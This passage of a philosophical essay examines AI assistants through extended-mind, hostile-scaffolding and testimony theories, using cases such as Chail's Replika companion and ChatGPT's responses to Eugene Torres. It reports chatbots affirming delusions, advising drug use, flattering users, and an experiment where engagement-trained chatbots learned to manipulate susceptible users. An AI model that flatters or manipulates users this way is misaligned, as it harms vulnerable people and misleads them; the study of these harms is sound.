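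Gruber (2025) made the same point about Torres, objecting that the Times had shown that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions but not that it caused them. The breakup and the ketamine could each have contributed. These explanations are not fully independent of ChatGPT, though, because it advised him to take more ketamine and stop his other medication. Making a delusion worse is also a serious harm, even if something else started it.

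We can't know what would have happened in either case without the chatbot. Chail already had a plan and a weapon, so he might well have gone to Windsor anyway, and without Sarai he might not have surrendered. But the transcripts do show that widely used chatbots wrote these things to people who were losing touch with reality. The responses Torres received were probably not unusual. The Times reports that Vie McCoy, of the research firm Morpheus Systems, gave 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as claims to be divine. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, affirmed the claims 68 per cent of the time.

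### Delusions shared with a chatbot

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) argues that a delusion like Chail's can be distributed across a person and a chatbot. She starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking is often spread across people, tools and surroundings. Like Heersmink, whose dimensions she uses, she treats such distribution as a matter of degree.

Either the user or the assistant can introduce errors into such shared thinking. Osler imagines that Otto asks an assistant, which keeps a record of their conversations, to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist, and the assistant might also generate a picture of him there. Osler considers this worse than receiving a false statement because Otto remembers by means of the assistant, so the error is in his own remembering.

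In Chail's case, the error began with the user. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for recording and thinking through his plan and a "quasi-Other", something that a user experiences as another person even while knowing that it is a program. Chail sometimes knew this. He once wrote that Sarai loved him because of its programming, and it replied that it was a robot "through and through".

The second function matters because people rely on each other to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask a partner whether they hear it too. A chatbot seems to offer the same kind of confirmation, but it can't hear the room, and it usually builds on whatever the user has told it. In Osler's example, she asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and offers advice on the family difficulty.

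Osler remarks that in the past Chail might have planned his attack in a journal. Chail did also keep a journal, in a draft email, where he called himself "a delusional mad bastard" who believed he belonged to a group from a science fiction franchise. The journal could not reply to this doubt, but when he put a similar one to Sarai, he got a reassuring answer. This supports Osler's view that a seeming other person adds something a notebook cannot.

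She also suggests, more speculatively, that Sarai helped turn Chail's belief into an act. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions, and she wonders whether Chail did because Sarai made his feel shared. But he bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika, which counts against this. He was also encouraged by figures he had seen and heard since childhood, which he sometimes described as angels. He told Blackwood they had said he was on the right path.

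Osler does not commit herself to the claim that Sarai was part of Chail's mind, and she grants that her main lessons hold even if readers reject distributed cognition altogether. The simulations of delusional spirals support this concession, since they produce the spiral while treating the user and chatbot as two separate agents. Adams and Aizawa would say that even the tightest feedback between the two is only coupling, which does not make the chatbot part of the user's mind.

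There is also a tension between Sarai's two functions. Confirmation is worth having only when it comes from someone else. If Sarai was part of Chail's mind, then its agreement was Chail agreeing with himself, and it could reassure him only because he failed to see this. Osler could reply that a long-married couple who recall a holiday together both supply the memory and confirm it for each other. But then the couple does the remembering, and neither partner has to be part of the other's mind. Her account works best as a description of a process that a person and a chatbot carry out together.

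Events after Chail's arrest give some evidence that his own brain was sustaining the delusion without Replika. In February 2022, when he was in hospital and presumably without the app, he still reported Sarai's presence. It disappeared only after he started antipsychotic medication in March. The conversations may have helped to form his beliefs about Sarai, but that would make Replika a cause of those beliefs rather than the place where they were kept. Otto's notebook is supposed to be where his belief is kept, so he loses the belief if he loses the notebook.

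### Slot machines and cuckoos

An assistant can therefore do serious harm whether or not it is part of anyone's mind. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett offer a way to describe such harm without settling that question. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. Scaffolding is benign if the change serves the person attempting the task, and hostile if it undermines that person's interests and serves those of another agent.

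A hostile scaffold needs a beneficiary as well as a victim, so scaffolding that is merely bad does not qualify. The beneficiary must also be "in the loop", meaning that they influence the structure's placement or important features. Suppose someone wastes so much time on a scheduling app that a competitor beats them to a contract. The app is hostile if the competitor recommended it in the hope that this would happen, but not if the competitor was just lucky. The same structure can be benign for one task and hostile for another.

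Their main example is a slot machine player deciding whether to keep playing. On early mechanical machines, players could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. On later machines, a random number generator decides the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 8,000. But if the machine draws from 60 outcomes for each reel, and only one gives the jackpot symbol, the chance is 1 in 216,000.

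The designer can also choose where the losing outcomes appear to stop. If 20 of the 60 lead to the blanks on either side of the jackpot symbol, that symbol lands just off the line on a third of spins, compared with a tenth on an unweighted reel. Several studies suggest that near misses keep people playing, though not all researchers accept this. A 1984 patent for the technique states that a machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has.

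Casinos go further by tracking individual players. One system estimated how much each player could lose before stopping, and sent an employee with vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos switched to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits to the machine. Timms and Spurrett call this scaffolding "deep" because much of the processing happens outside the player's head, whereas a misleading sign would be shallow.

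They connect hostile scaffolding with the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it, to a beaver's dam or the behaviour of another animal. A cuckoo chick's rapid calls make a reed warbler work to feed it, although the warbler gains nothing. Clark has often compared extended minds to a spider and its web, another of Dawkins's examples. In a later paper, *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett notes that Dawkins wrote far more about parasites.

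Spurrett imagines a reed warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could keep the bird working by pushing a marker out. The chick would not need to deceive the warbler's senses or get inside its brain, because the bird keeps part of its memory in the nest. Anyone who thinks with outside resources is vulnerable in the same way. Someone could manipulate Otto, for example, by altering his notebook.

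Sterelny, whose notion of hostility Timms and Spurrett adopt, thinks this danger is mostly confined to high-stakes dealings between individuals. Nobody would print false underground maps to mislead one passenger, since the fraud would be expensive and other maps would expose it. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment and profits from anyone who walks in, and that the owner of a phone app has similar control. Their argument is stronger for assistants, because an assistant writes a different response for each user, so users can't compare what they have read as easily as passengers who all see the same map.

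### Assistants that keep people talking

When a company tunes an assistant to keep people engaged, the assistant changes the demands of deciding whether to end the conversation and whether to believe what it has told the user. The company is involved, since it trains the model and can revise it. The two remaining criteria, harm to the user and benefit to the company, are harder to establish.

Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026), in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, argue that chatbot companions meet both. They say that users become addictively dependent, risk losing social and moral skills, and will probably be less motivated to seek out other people, while the company that shapes the chatbot profits from their loneliness. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) also lists simulated emotional and sexual intimacy as a manipulative design, because it may serve engagement or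 revenue regardless of the user's wellbeing. Chail's conversations contain a possible example. A week after he joined Replika, which offered erotic role play, Sarai asked how he felt about role play and suggested a romantic one.

The evidence of harm to typical users is mixed. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant made people only slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Osler also allows that an AI companion could reduce loneliness and shame. So Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne's conclusion is more plausible for heavy and isolated users than for users in general.

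The benefit to the company also depends on how it makes money. A casino earns more from every extra spin of a slot machine. A company that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on someone who talks for 16 hours a day, because each reply costs money to produce. But it gains if the attachment makes the user renew, and Torres was trying to renew during his delusion. An assistant that carried advertising would be closer to the slot machine, because more use could bring in more revenue.

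Sycophancy can qualify as hostile even if nobody meant to exploit anyone. Spurrett says that planning is unnecessary, though the scheduling example might suggest otherwise. A cuckoo, for instance, exploits other birds without intending to. He predicts that a method of manipulation will probably occur if its benefits to the producer outweigh its drawbacks and some process of selection can produce it. Such processes include natural selection, training a model on users' reactions, and companies' practice of testing new versions on some of their users and keeping whatever works.

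An experiment described in the Times shows how this could happen. Micah Carroll and his colleagues found that chatbots optimised for engagement learned to manipulate the most susceptible fictional users while behaving normally with the rest. A chatbot told one user, described as a former drug addict, that a small amount of heroin would be fine if it helped him work. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but training reinforced it because it worked on that kind of user.

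Sycophancy is therefore hostile when it persists because it is profitable, even if nobody at the company has noticed the connection. Sycophancy that has some other source and benefits no one is bad scaffolding, but it isn't hostile. Yang and colleagues found that much of it is present before preference training begins, and a person who runs a free model at home may get flattery that earns nobody anything. It can become hostile later if a company measures the flattery, sees that it keeps customers, and leaves it in place. OpenAI instead withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's sycophancy is hostile, because they would need to know why the company kept one version and rejected another.

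### A disqualified part or a defective one

A hostile assistant might still be part of its user's mind. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in *Introduction*, take no side on whether outside resources are ever parts of minds. Anyone who accepts the extended mind thesis has to say either that deception disqualifies an assistant from being part of a mind, or that a deceptive assistant is a defective part, like a biased memory.

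The argument for disqualifying a deceptive assistant is that it serves somebody else's interests, while a person's memory serves their own, however badly. But the trust-and-glue conditions don't require a resource to be accurate or to serve its user's interests. Adding such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with the Parity Principle, since parts of the brain can fail it. For example, rabies makes an infected animal more likely to bite, which spreads the virus, yet the brain that produces the biting is still the animal's own. Spurrett adds that parts of a person may pursue goals that conflict with the person's overall interests.

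The view that the assistant is a defective part of the mind is easier to defend, but the assistant can store Otto's beliefs only if its answers are stable. Suppose a shop pays for Otto's assistant to send museum-goers to 51st Street, and the assistant gives him that address however he asks. The answer is stable, he trusts it, and it guides where he walks, so it could be his false standing belief. An assistant that changes the address to suit his wording cannot hold a standing belief for him, because its answers are inconsistent, not because they are dishonest. It may still be a defective part of how he reasons.

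Whether the assistant is part of Otto's mind makes less difference to blame than we might expect. If it isn't, Otto is like the victim of a swindler, and we ask whether he was careless to trust it. If it is, the mistake is his own, as if he had misremembered something. But people can also have an excuse for their own mental states, for instance when somebody has drugged their drink, and whoever drugged it is still to blame. On both views, the company may be at fault, and we have to ask what Otto could reasonably have noticed.

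Chail's case shows that a court can sentence someone without drawing the distinction. Hilliard counted among Chail's delusions the belief that he could reach an entity called Sarai through a chatbot. For the treason offence, he reduced the term from 80 months to 66 because of Chail's mental disorder, then reduced it again for the guilty plea. He made no separate reduction for what the chatbot had written.

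The views differ more about interference. Spurrett suggests that manipulating an outside process may be a more serious harm if that process helps make someone who they are. Osler retells an example from Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in an app. The company changes its free service, and the app starts showing him the ten most popular places instead. He visits them, believing they are his own favourites. If the app is part of his memory, the company has altered his memory, rather than just given him a worse product without telling him.

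If changing an assistant interferes with its users' minds, so does repairing it. OpenAI would have interfered with many users' minds when it released the flattering update and again when it withdrew it. Users can experience such changes as a loss. The Times describes Alexander Taylor, who had diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and fell in love with a character in ChatGPT called Juliet. He came to believe that OpenAI had killed her, and he wanted revenge. Police later shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. His death is a reason for companies to take care when they withdraw or alter something people depend on, though it doesn't show that Juliet was part of his mind. A defender of the defective-part view can compare repair to medical treatment, which also changes a person's mind and which we allow under rules about consent and emergencies.

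If harmfulness disqualifies an assistant from being part of a mind, that suggests its maker has the ordinary duties of someone who sells advice, which are to avoid deceiving people, test for known faults, and warn users. The psychologist Todd Essig told the Times that a line saying ChatGPT can make mistakes was not enough, and proposed repeated reminders and exercises before first use. If such an assistant can be part of a mind, its maker's duties look more like those of a company that makes brain implants. The maker would also have to give notice of changes, get consent to them where possible, and avoid cutting users off abruptly.

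But if the stricter duties applied only to assistants that are part of a user's mind, and deception disqualified an assistant from being part of one, a company could escape those duties by deceiving its users. It makes more sense to base the duties on how heavily people rely on an assistant and how much the company knows about that reliance, which doesn't require a theory of where minds end. The existing lawsuits don't require one either. In November 2025, according to The Logic, seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, claiming that conversations with ChatGPT had caused delusional behaviour and mental health crises. Their difficulty will be proving that the conversations were the cause.

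## What theories of testimony say about believing an assistant

People learn most of what they know about distant places and past events from what others say or write. Philosophers call this testimony and disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing it. They developed their theories for human speakers, but humans also flatter, mislead and change their answers to suit the question. We can therefore ask what each theory implies for someone who treats an assistant as a separate source, like a stranger giving directions.

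### Reasons to think a speaker reliable

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, independent of the speaker's word, to think the speaker is reliable and sincere. David Hume gave the classic version in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), arguing that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. He thought we should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too insistently.

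An assistant contradicts itself if it answers 53rd Street to a neutral question and 51st to a leading one, and the company behind it may have an interest in the answer. Hume's advice about a witness's manner helps less, because an assistant can sound just as fluent when it is wrong. Sycophancy also interferes with the experience Hume wanted us to rely on. That experience counts only if users have compared the assistant's answers with the facts rather than with their own opinions.

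Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) asks less of hearers than Hume did. They must assess whether a speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion, but they need not show that testimony in general is reliable. People do this by monitoring the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, and Fricker thinks they do much of it without noticing. They can draw on a lifetime's knowledge of other people's motives and expressions, but they have no comparable knowledge of assistants. *On Trusting Chatbots* (Magnus 2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. On Fricker's view, then, users who know nothing about how assistants go wrong should not simply believe them, though users who have learned where an assistant does well can believe it there.

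### Belief by default

Anti-reductionists think a hearer may believe what a speaker says without special reasons, unless there is a reason for doubt (a "defeater"). Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), held that nature has given people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe each other. Children, on his view, start by believing everything and learn caution when they meet deceit. C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) criticizes Hume's alternative, that we trust testimony because experience has shown it to be reliable. If Hume meant each person's own experience, nobody has checked more than a tiny share of the reports they accept. If he meant humanity's collective experience, we know about most of that through testimony, so his argument is circular.

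In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argues that we may accept an intelligible message that someone presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. He reasons that an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, and that one function of reason is to present truths regardless of anyone's special interests.

An assistant's replies are intelligible, but the reasons for believing them by default are weaker than they are for a person's. Reid attributed natural honesty to people. An assistant may acquire something like it from the text people wrote, but companies then train it towards replies that raters like. If training favours some sentences because they please raters, the fact that they are intelligible is weaker evidence that they are true.

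Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) uses an example to show the limits of default trust. Sam sees an alien drop what looks like a diary in English, and reads in it that tigers ate some of the inhabitants of the writer's planet. He has no reason to doubt this, but he doesn't know whether these aliens joke, lie or use English words as we do, and Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe it. The first people to use chatbots were in a slightly similar position. Users today can know much more, including that assistants flatter. That knowledge is a defeater, a reason to doubt what an assistant says, and even anti-reductionists hold that someone with a defeater needs a reason to believe. Reductionists and anti-reductionists then disagree mainly about users who have heard nothing either way.

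### Taking someone's word

Other philosophers think both camps overlook what a speaker does in telling somebody something. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), borrows an example from Paul Grice. A photograph of a man's wife with her lover is evidence of the affair whatever the person showing it intends, but a drawing of the same scene gives the husband no reason to believe in the affair unless he accepts the artist's word. Moran argues that a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a statement by taking responsibility for its truth. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust, which a hearer may accept if the speaker is trustworthy and there is no good reason for distrust.

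An article in The Conversation applies this assurance theory to ChatGPT. If I tell you it will rain and you discover that I was guessing, I have let you down even if it rains, because my guarantee was empty. ChatGPT could give a guarantee only if it could take responsibility for its words. Sparrow (2025) argues in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. A doctor who checks an assistant's advice and repeats it to a patient accepts that responsibility, while a company that warns that its assistant can make mistakes seems to be declining it.

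On this theory, sycophancy and answers that change with the wording of a question are almost side issues, since even a perfectly candid and consistent assistant could not give its word. Deception matters more, because a company that advertises its assistant as honest has given its own assurance and can break it. But an incompetent adviser can accept full responsibility for terrible advice, so the hearer still needs some reason to think the speaker competent.

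Annette Baier drew a related distinction, between trust and mere reliance, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, as someone they trusted could, because they were only relying on him. Many philosophers infer that we can rely on machines but never trust them. Löschke, in *Credible LLMs*, proposes judging language models by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness. Ryder (2026), in *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models*, keeps the word "betrayal" but defines it by what a model does, without reference to a mind or a motive.

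In Baier's terms, Otto relies on his notebook but does not trust it, although Clark's condition is often called a trust condition. The distinction matters in practice because someone who trusts an adviser expects the adviser to take care on his behalf, and may not look for errors that a careful adviser would have avoided. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls this care "audience-orientation", meaning responsiveness to the needs of those who depend on a source, and requires it alongside competence. A sycophantic assistant responds to what its users would like to hear rather than to what they need, and they can mistake this for care.

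### The statement instead of the speaker

Lackey argues that we learn from what speakers say, whatever they believe. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who thinks the theory of evolution is false but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils can learn from her that the theory is true, although she doesn't know it herself. Lackey requires that the statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it and no undefeated defeater.

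Lackey's theory suits assistants better than the others do because it does not depend on what, if anything, an assistant believes, although Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons. It also allows the same assistant to be a good source for one answer and a bad source for another. If Otto asks a neutral question about where the museum is, the answer "53rd Street" is reliable if the assistant would not have given it had the museum been elsewhere. "Yes, 51st" is unreliable if the assistant says it because Otto did. A company's hidden motives make an answer unreliable only if they distort it.

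It is difficult to decide how broadly to group the statements. An assistant's answers about addresses might be right 99 per cent of the time, while its answers to Otto's leading questions about addresses are right much less often. "Yes, 51st" belongs to both groups. The narrower group seems right here because the leading question helps to produce the answer. But Lackey's theory has no general rule for choosing the group, and every theory that appeals to reliability has the same problem.

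### Known flattery as a defeater

The philosopher John Pollock showed that a defeater can remove the support for a belief without giving any reason to think the belief false. In a case like his, a wall looks red to you. If its owner tells you that it is white, you have a reason to think it isn't red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence of that, because it would look red even if it were white.

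Known sycophancy is a defeater like the lamp. If Otto has said he thinks the museum is on 51st Street, and knows the assistant would probably agree whether or not he was right, its agreement gives him no reason to believe or reject the address. He has only the reasons he had before he asked. The defeater is weaker if the assistant only occasionally gives in to users, and measured rates of sycophancy vary so much that "chatbots flatter people" is only a rough guide to any one chatbot. The defeater may be strongest where people most want confirmation. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist quoted in Sentinel Colorado, says that models become more sycophantic as users become more emphatic.

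An assistant's tendency to flatter is no reason to doubt it when it disagrees with the user. If Otto says 51st Street and the assistant tells him it is 53rd, the answer can't be flattery, so he should take it as seriously as he would from a source that never flatters, provided that the assistant doesn't contradict people at random. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which concerns how AI systems should weigh their own sources, makes the same point about people: a claim's plausibility depends partly on whether it departs from the position we expect the speaker to take.

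An assistant cannot tailor its answer to Otto's view if he has not revealed one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tests models on each question with and without a user's mistaken belief, and counts only the errors that the belief produced as sycophantic. Someone who learns only that a model makes sycophantic errors has no new reason to doubt its answers to neutral questions. But the paper also found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so an ingratiating manner may be a sign of other faults.

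When a friend praises a bad novel to its author's face, he puts comfort before truth, and we may wonder whether he does the same on other subjects. Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, asks whether a model could have such an epistemic vice without being an agent, because its training combined many people's preferences. Even if it could, we would need evidence that the vice also affects its answers to questions on which the user has no stake or opinion.

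Users can reveal their views without stating them, through leading wording, an earlier conversation or a stored profile. Someone who asks whether his own poem is good also makes it obvious which answer he would welcome. More of a long-standing user's questions may therefore be affected by such cues than he thinks.

Possible deception gives Otto reason to doubt more answers than sycophancy does, because he can often tell when he has voiced an opinion but usually can't tell which answers are worth money to somebody else. Sensitivity to wording gives him reason to doubt any answer he has obtained with only one wording, but he can remove much of that doubt by rewording the question in a new conversation.

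Lackey separates the doubts a person has from the doubts he ought to have, given his evidence, and thinks either can defeat a belief. A user's belief could therefore be defeated even if he has never heard of sycophancy. Eugene Torres, an accountant, didn't know that ChatGPT tended to flatter, although OpenAI had publicly withdrawn an update for that fault shortly before his delusion began. It seems harsh to say that he should have followed the news about model updates, but less harsh to say that he should have doubted the chatbot when it told him he could fly.

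Theories of testimony apply when people take an assistant's word for something. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* distinguishes testimony from verification, in which people inspect a proof or transparent demonstration for themselves and the source's credibility adds nothing. They can therefore rely on a valid proof they have checked even if it came from a sycophantic assistant, but few questions can be settled this way.

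In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, Eisikovits and Turner summarise their February 2026 paper on the ethics of sycophancy. They argue that sycophancy damages people's capacity to know the truth. For example, a general asking whether a division is ready for combat, or a patient choosing a procedure, needs accurate information but may get a pleasing answer instead. They also argue that sycophancy makes people worse at seeing their own weaknesses. Both are harms to users who believe the flattery.

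Eisikovits and Turner also describe users who suspect flattery and keep wondering whether their ideas are really that brilliant. They class this as a psychological harm, but it is also a loss of knowledge. Someone whose idea is brilliant can't learn that from an assistant known to flatter, because it would have praised a bad idea too. A warning about flattery can protect users from false beliefs, but it doesn't give them the information that honest praise would have.

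### Whether machines testify at all

Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, says the orthodox view is that they cannot, and lists Coady, Lackey and Sanford Goldberg among those who hold it. On this view, we learn from an assistant at most in the way we learn from a thermometer. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this view assumes a testifier must intend to inform, be subject to standards of rationality and responsibility, and be something we can trust as well as rely on.

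Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, had already questioned such a sharp division. When an airline employee announces a gate over a loudspeaker, passengers learn it by testimony. If a computer announces it in the same words, they learn it in the same way, which makes it hard to justify calling it something else. Goldberg replies that a human speaker is responsible for the particular claim, whereas a thermometer's makers vouch only for its general reliability. Freiman and Miller respond with the example of a constable who sends a paperboy to ask how the constable's wife is. The question passes through two neighbours to the wife, and the reply "She's fine" comes back the same way. Everyone but the wife is responsible only for passing the message on accurately, yet we would still call the reply testimony.

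They propose the term "quasi-testimony" for output that is designed to resemble testimony and conforms to a norm like the one for human speakers in the same setting. The term fits the gate announcement well but a sycophantic reply badly. A reply that follows the user's opinion instead of the facts breaks the norm, so on a strict reading it is not even quasi-testimony, although a human lie is still testimony. Philip Nickel, whose work they build on, has a better account of deliberate cases. He says a machine's speech is insincere if its designer knows that it has the function of reporting the truth and programs it to do otherwise for some further end. One real example is a call centre recording that says you are third in line, when the number was chosen only because it might keep you from hanging up. An assistant built to send museum-goers to a shop would be insincere in this sense, but one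 that flatters because of an accident of training would not.

Freiman and Miller kept the prefix "quasi" partly because machines could not joke or cope with questions outside their programmed setting. They expected this to last as long as machines were digital and ran on code, though they added that history might prove them wrong. Assistants now joke and cope with such questions. Freiman and Miller also said that human speakers, unlike machines, have moral worth, and this difference does not depend on how well a machine talks.

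Freiman's later concept, "AI-testimony", leaves out the norm. Under this definition, a person gains knowledge if an AI generates a true statement, no other human is directly involved, and the person experiences the statement much as he would experience human testimony. This is too generous. Suppose Otto correctly guesses that the museum is on 53rd Street, and his assistant agrees but would have agreed to any street. Otto would still count as knowing the address.

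Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, objects to the whole approach. People pass on knowledge by speaking cooperatively, which involves caring about getting things right for the listener. He regards this care as a kind of respect, and thinks we owe respect to anyone who shows it to us in a shared undertaking. Since we don't owe language models respect, he concludes that they don't speak cooperatively and can't assert anything. He may be right about assertion, but Otto needs the correct address, and a system could reliably supply it without Otto owing it respect. Almotahari allows for this, suggesting that models may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do.

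Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) takes the idea of chatbot assertion seriously but also finds the objections to it weighty. Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* suggests that models assert in some senses of the word and not in others. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) recommends treating assistants as if they were human testifiers where the comparison helps, without claiming that they are. Unless assurance theory is correct, this is enough for deciding what to believe, because reliability and defeaters matter in the same way whether an answer counts as testimony or as an instrument reading.

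### Schneider's case against justification

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, argues that chatbots don't give ordinary users justified beliefs under either of the main approaches to justification. She thinks their fabricated answers, bias, sycophancy and erratic behaviour make them too unreliable to satisfy reliabilists. Internalists require reasons that the believer can be aware of. The user would therefore have to know how the system produced an answer, where its reasons came from, that nobody had tampered with it, and how to trace a mistake, a list Schneider credits to Steven Gubka. Users could in principle rely on experts instead, but even experts can seldom meet these requirements, and companies keep many details secret.

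The reliabilist half of the argument is dated, since she was writing about the models of August 2024. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards, but agrees that they fail internalist ones. Listing a chatbot's faults also doesn't establish that it is unreliable overall, because it can be reliable on facts such as capital cities even if it is very unreliable about its user's quarrels.

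The internalist half sets a standard that human experts don't meet either. No patient knows how a doctor's brain arrived at a diagnosis, and the doctor couldn't trace every belief behind it. Patients judge by qualifications and results. Schneider could answer that a doctor can at least explain her reasoning, whereas a chatbot's explanation may be another fabrication. That is a difference, but a user who can check the explanation doesn't need it to describe accurately how the chatbot reached its answer.

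It is harder to answer her point that evidence about one version does not automatically extend to the next. Users' knowledge of when the assistant flatters also goes out of date. Eisikovits and Turner want companies to publish sycophancy audits of their models, which could give users a reason to believe a new version without having to understand how it works.

### Witness and part of the hearer

A hearer who monitors a speaker is still learning from testimony. Fricker requires monitoring, and anti-reductionists can accept it too, since hearers have to notice reasons to doubt what they are told. If Otto doubts a stranger's directions and asks someone else, the stranger has still given testimony, and Otto may still believe the other things the stranger told him. On Clark's account, the same doubt about his notebook would stop it from being part of Otto's mind.

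Fricker and Clark are closer than this contrast suggests, because Fricker's monitoring is often unconscious and Clark accepts unconscious monitoring of tools. They differ once a hearer starts to doubt consciously, as a user should after learning about sycophancy. The user can still treat the assistant as a witness, but under Clark's conditions it no longer counts as part of his mind, at least on the questions he doubts it on.

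The same person can serve as part of someone's memory on one question and give them testimony on another. Clark and Chalmers discuss an interdependent couple. Suppose that Otto has relied on his wife for addresses for thirty years. If what she remembers is already his belief, she tells him nothing new when she says "53rd Street". She is acting as his memory, and her answer is no more a second opinion than Inga's own recollection is. But when he asks her whether he was rude at dinner, he wants her judgment because it isn't his.

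Now suppose Otto's wife tells him the museum is on 51st Street because she would rather he missed the exhibition. She has betrayed him, which Inga's memory can't do to Inga even when it fails. That suggests his wife was giving him testimony about addresses all along, rather than serving as part of his memory. A defender of the extended mind could answer that she both stores his belief and controls his access to it, and that her lie affects only the access. This seems right, but it means her memory can serve as his only while she is willing to report it faithfully, so Otto depends on her willingness even though he doesn't need to check it.

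An assistant could meet the same requirement on some questions. If it stores Otto's appointments and reports them identically however he asks, it can serve as his memory for them and still be a witness when he asks about a country he has never visited. A couple have had decades to learn when each partner is serving as the other's memory and when as a witness. The assistant answers in the same fluent manner in both roles, so Otto may carry the habit of not checking from his appointments to its advice. When he has let slip what he thinks and the assistant merely echoes him, it can serve as neither memory nor witness, because it has no stable answer that could have been his belief before he asked, and as a witness it can only repeat his own evidence.

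## What calibrated reliance would require

Calibrated reliance means trusting a source on each kind of question to the degree that it is accurate there. An assistant that reports Otto's appointments accurately may still take his side in every quarrel, so he shouldn't trust it equally on both. People can fall short of calibrated reliance by trusting too little as well as too much. Otto could meet the definition either by checking every answer or by having learned which answers to accept without thinking.

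### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments measure appropriate reliance, a slightly different concept, which means following an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures of it that later studies have used. To calculate them, researchers have a person answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Researchers need both measures because someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

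Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 30 per cent of the time and held firm against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time. Those who also saw which words had most influenced the verdict switched correctly 39 per cent of the time, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and held firm about as often. Even with this help, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

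Later studies have not found a much better way to help. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people switch correctly more often but hold firm less often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, but not better at telling good advice from bad. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that people often can't make this distinction and that explanations have rarely helped. Researchers also haven't settled how to measure appropriate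 reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, found that researchers use three main approaches and have done little to establish whether any is valid across different subjects.

Both of Schemmer's measures leave out every case where the AI agrees with the person's first answer. In these cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Leaving them out is reasonable if the advice doesn't depend on what the person thinks, but a sycophantic assistant does most of its harm by agreeing.

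The earlier comparison of an honest source with a sycophantic one shows how much the measures could miss. The user alone was right on 700 of 1,000 questions. Suppose she handles every disagreement perfectly, and so scores 100 per cent on both measures with either source. She gets 940 answers right with the honest source but only 715 with the sycophant, which contradicts just 15 of her 300 errors. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. By that definition, even her use of the sycophant is appropriate, because 715 is more than her own 700 and the sycophant's 680.

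### What a yes is worth

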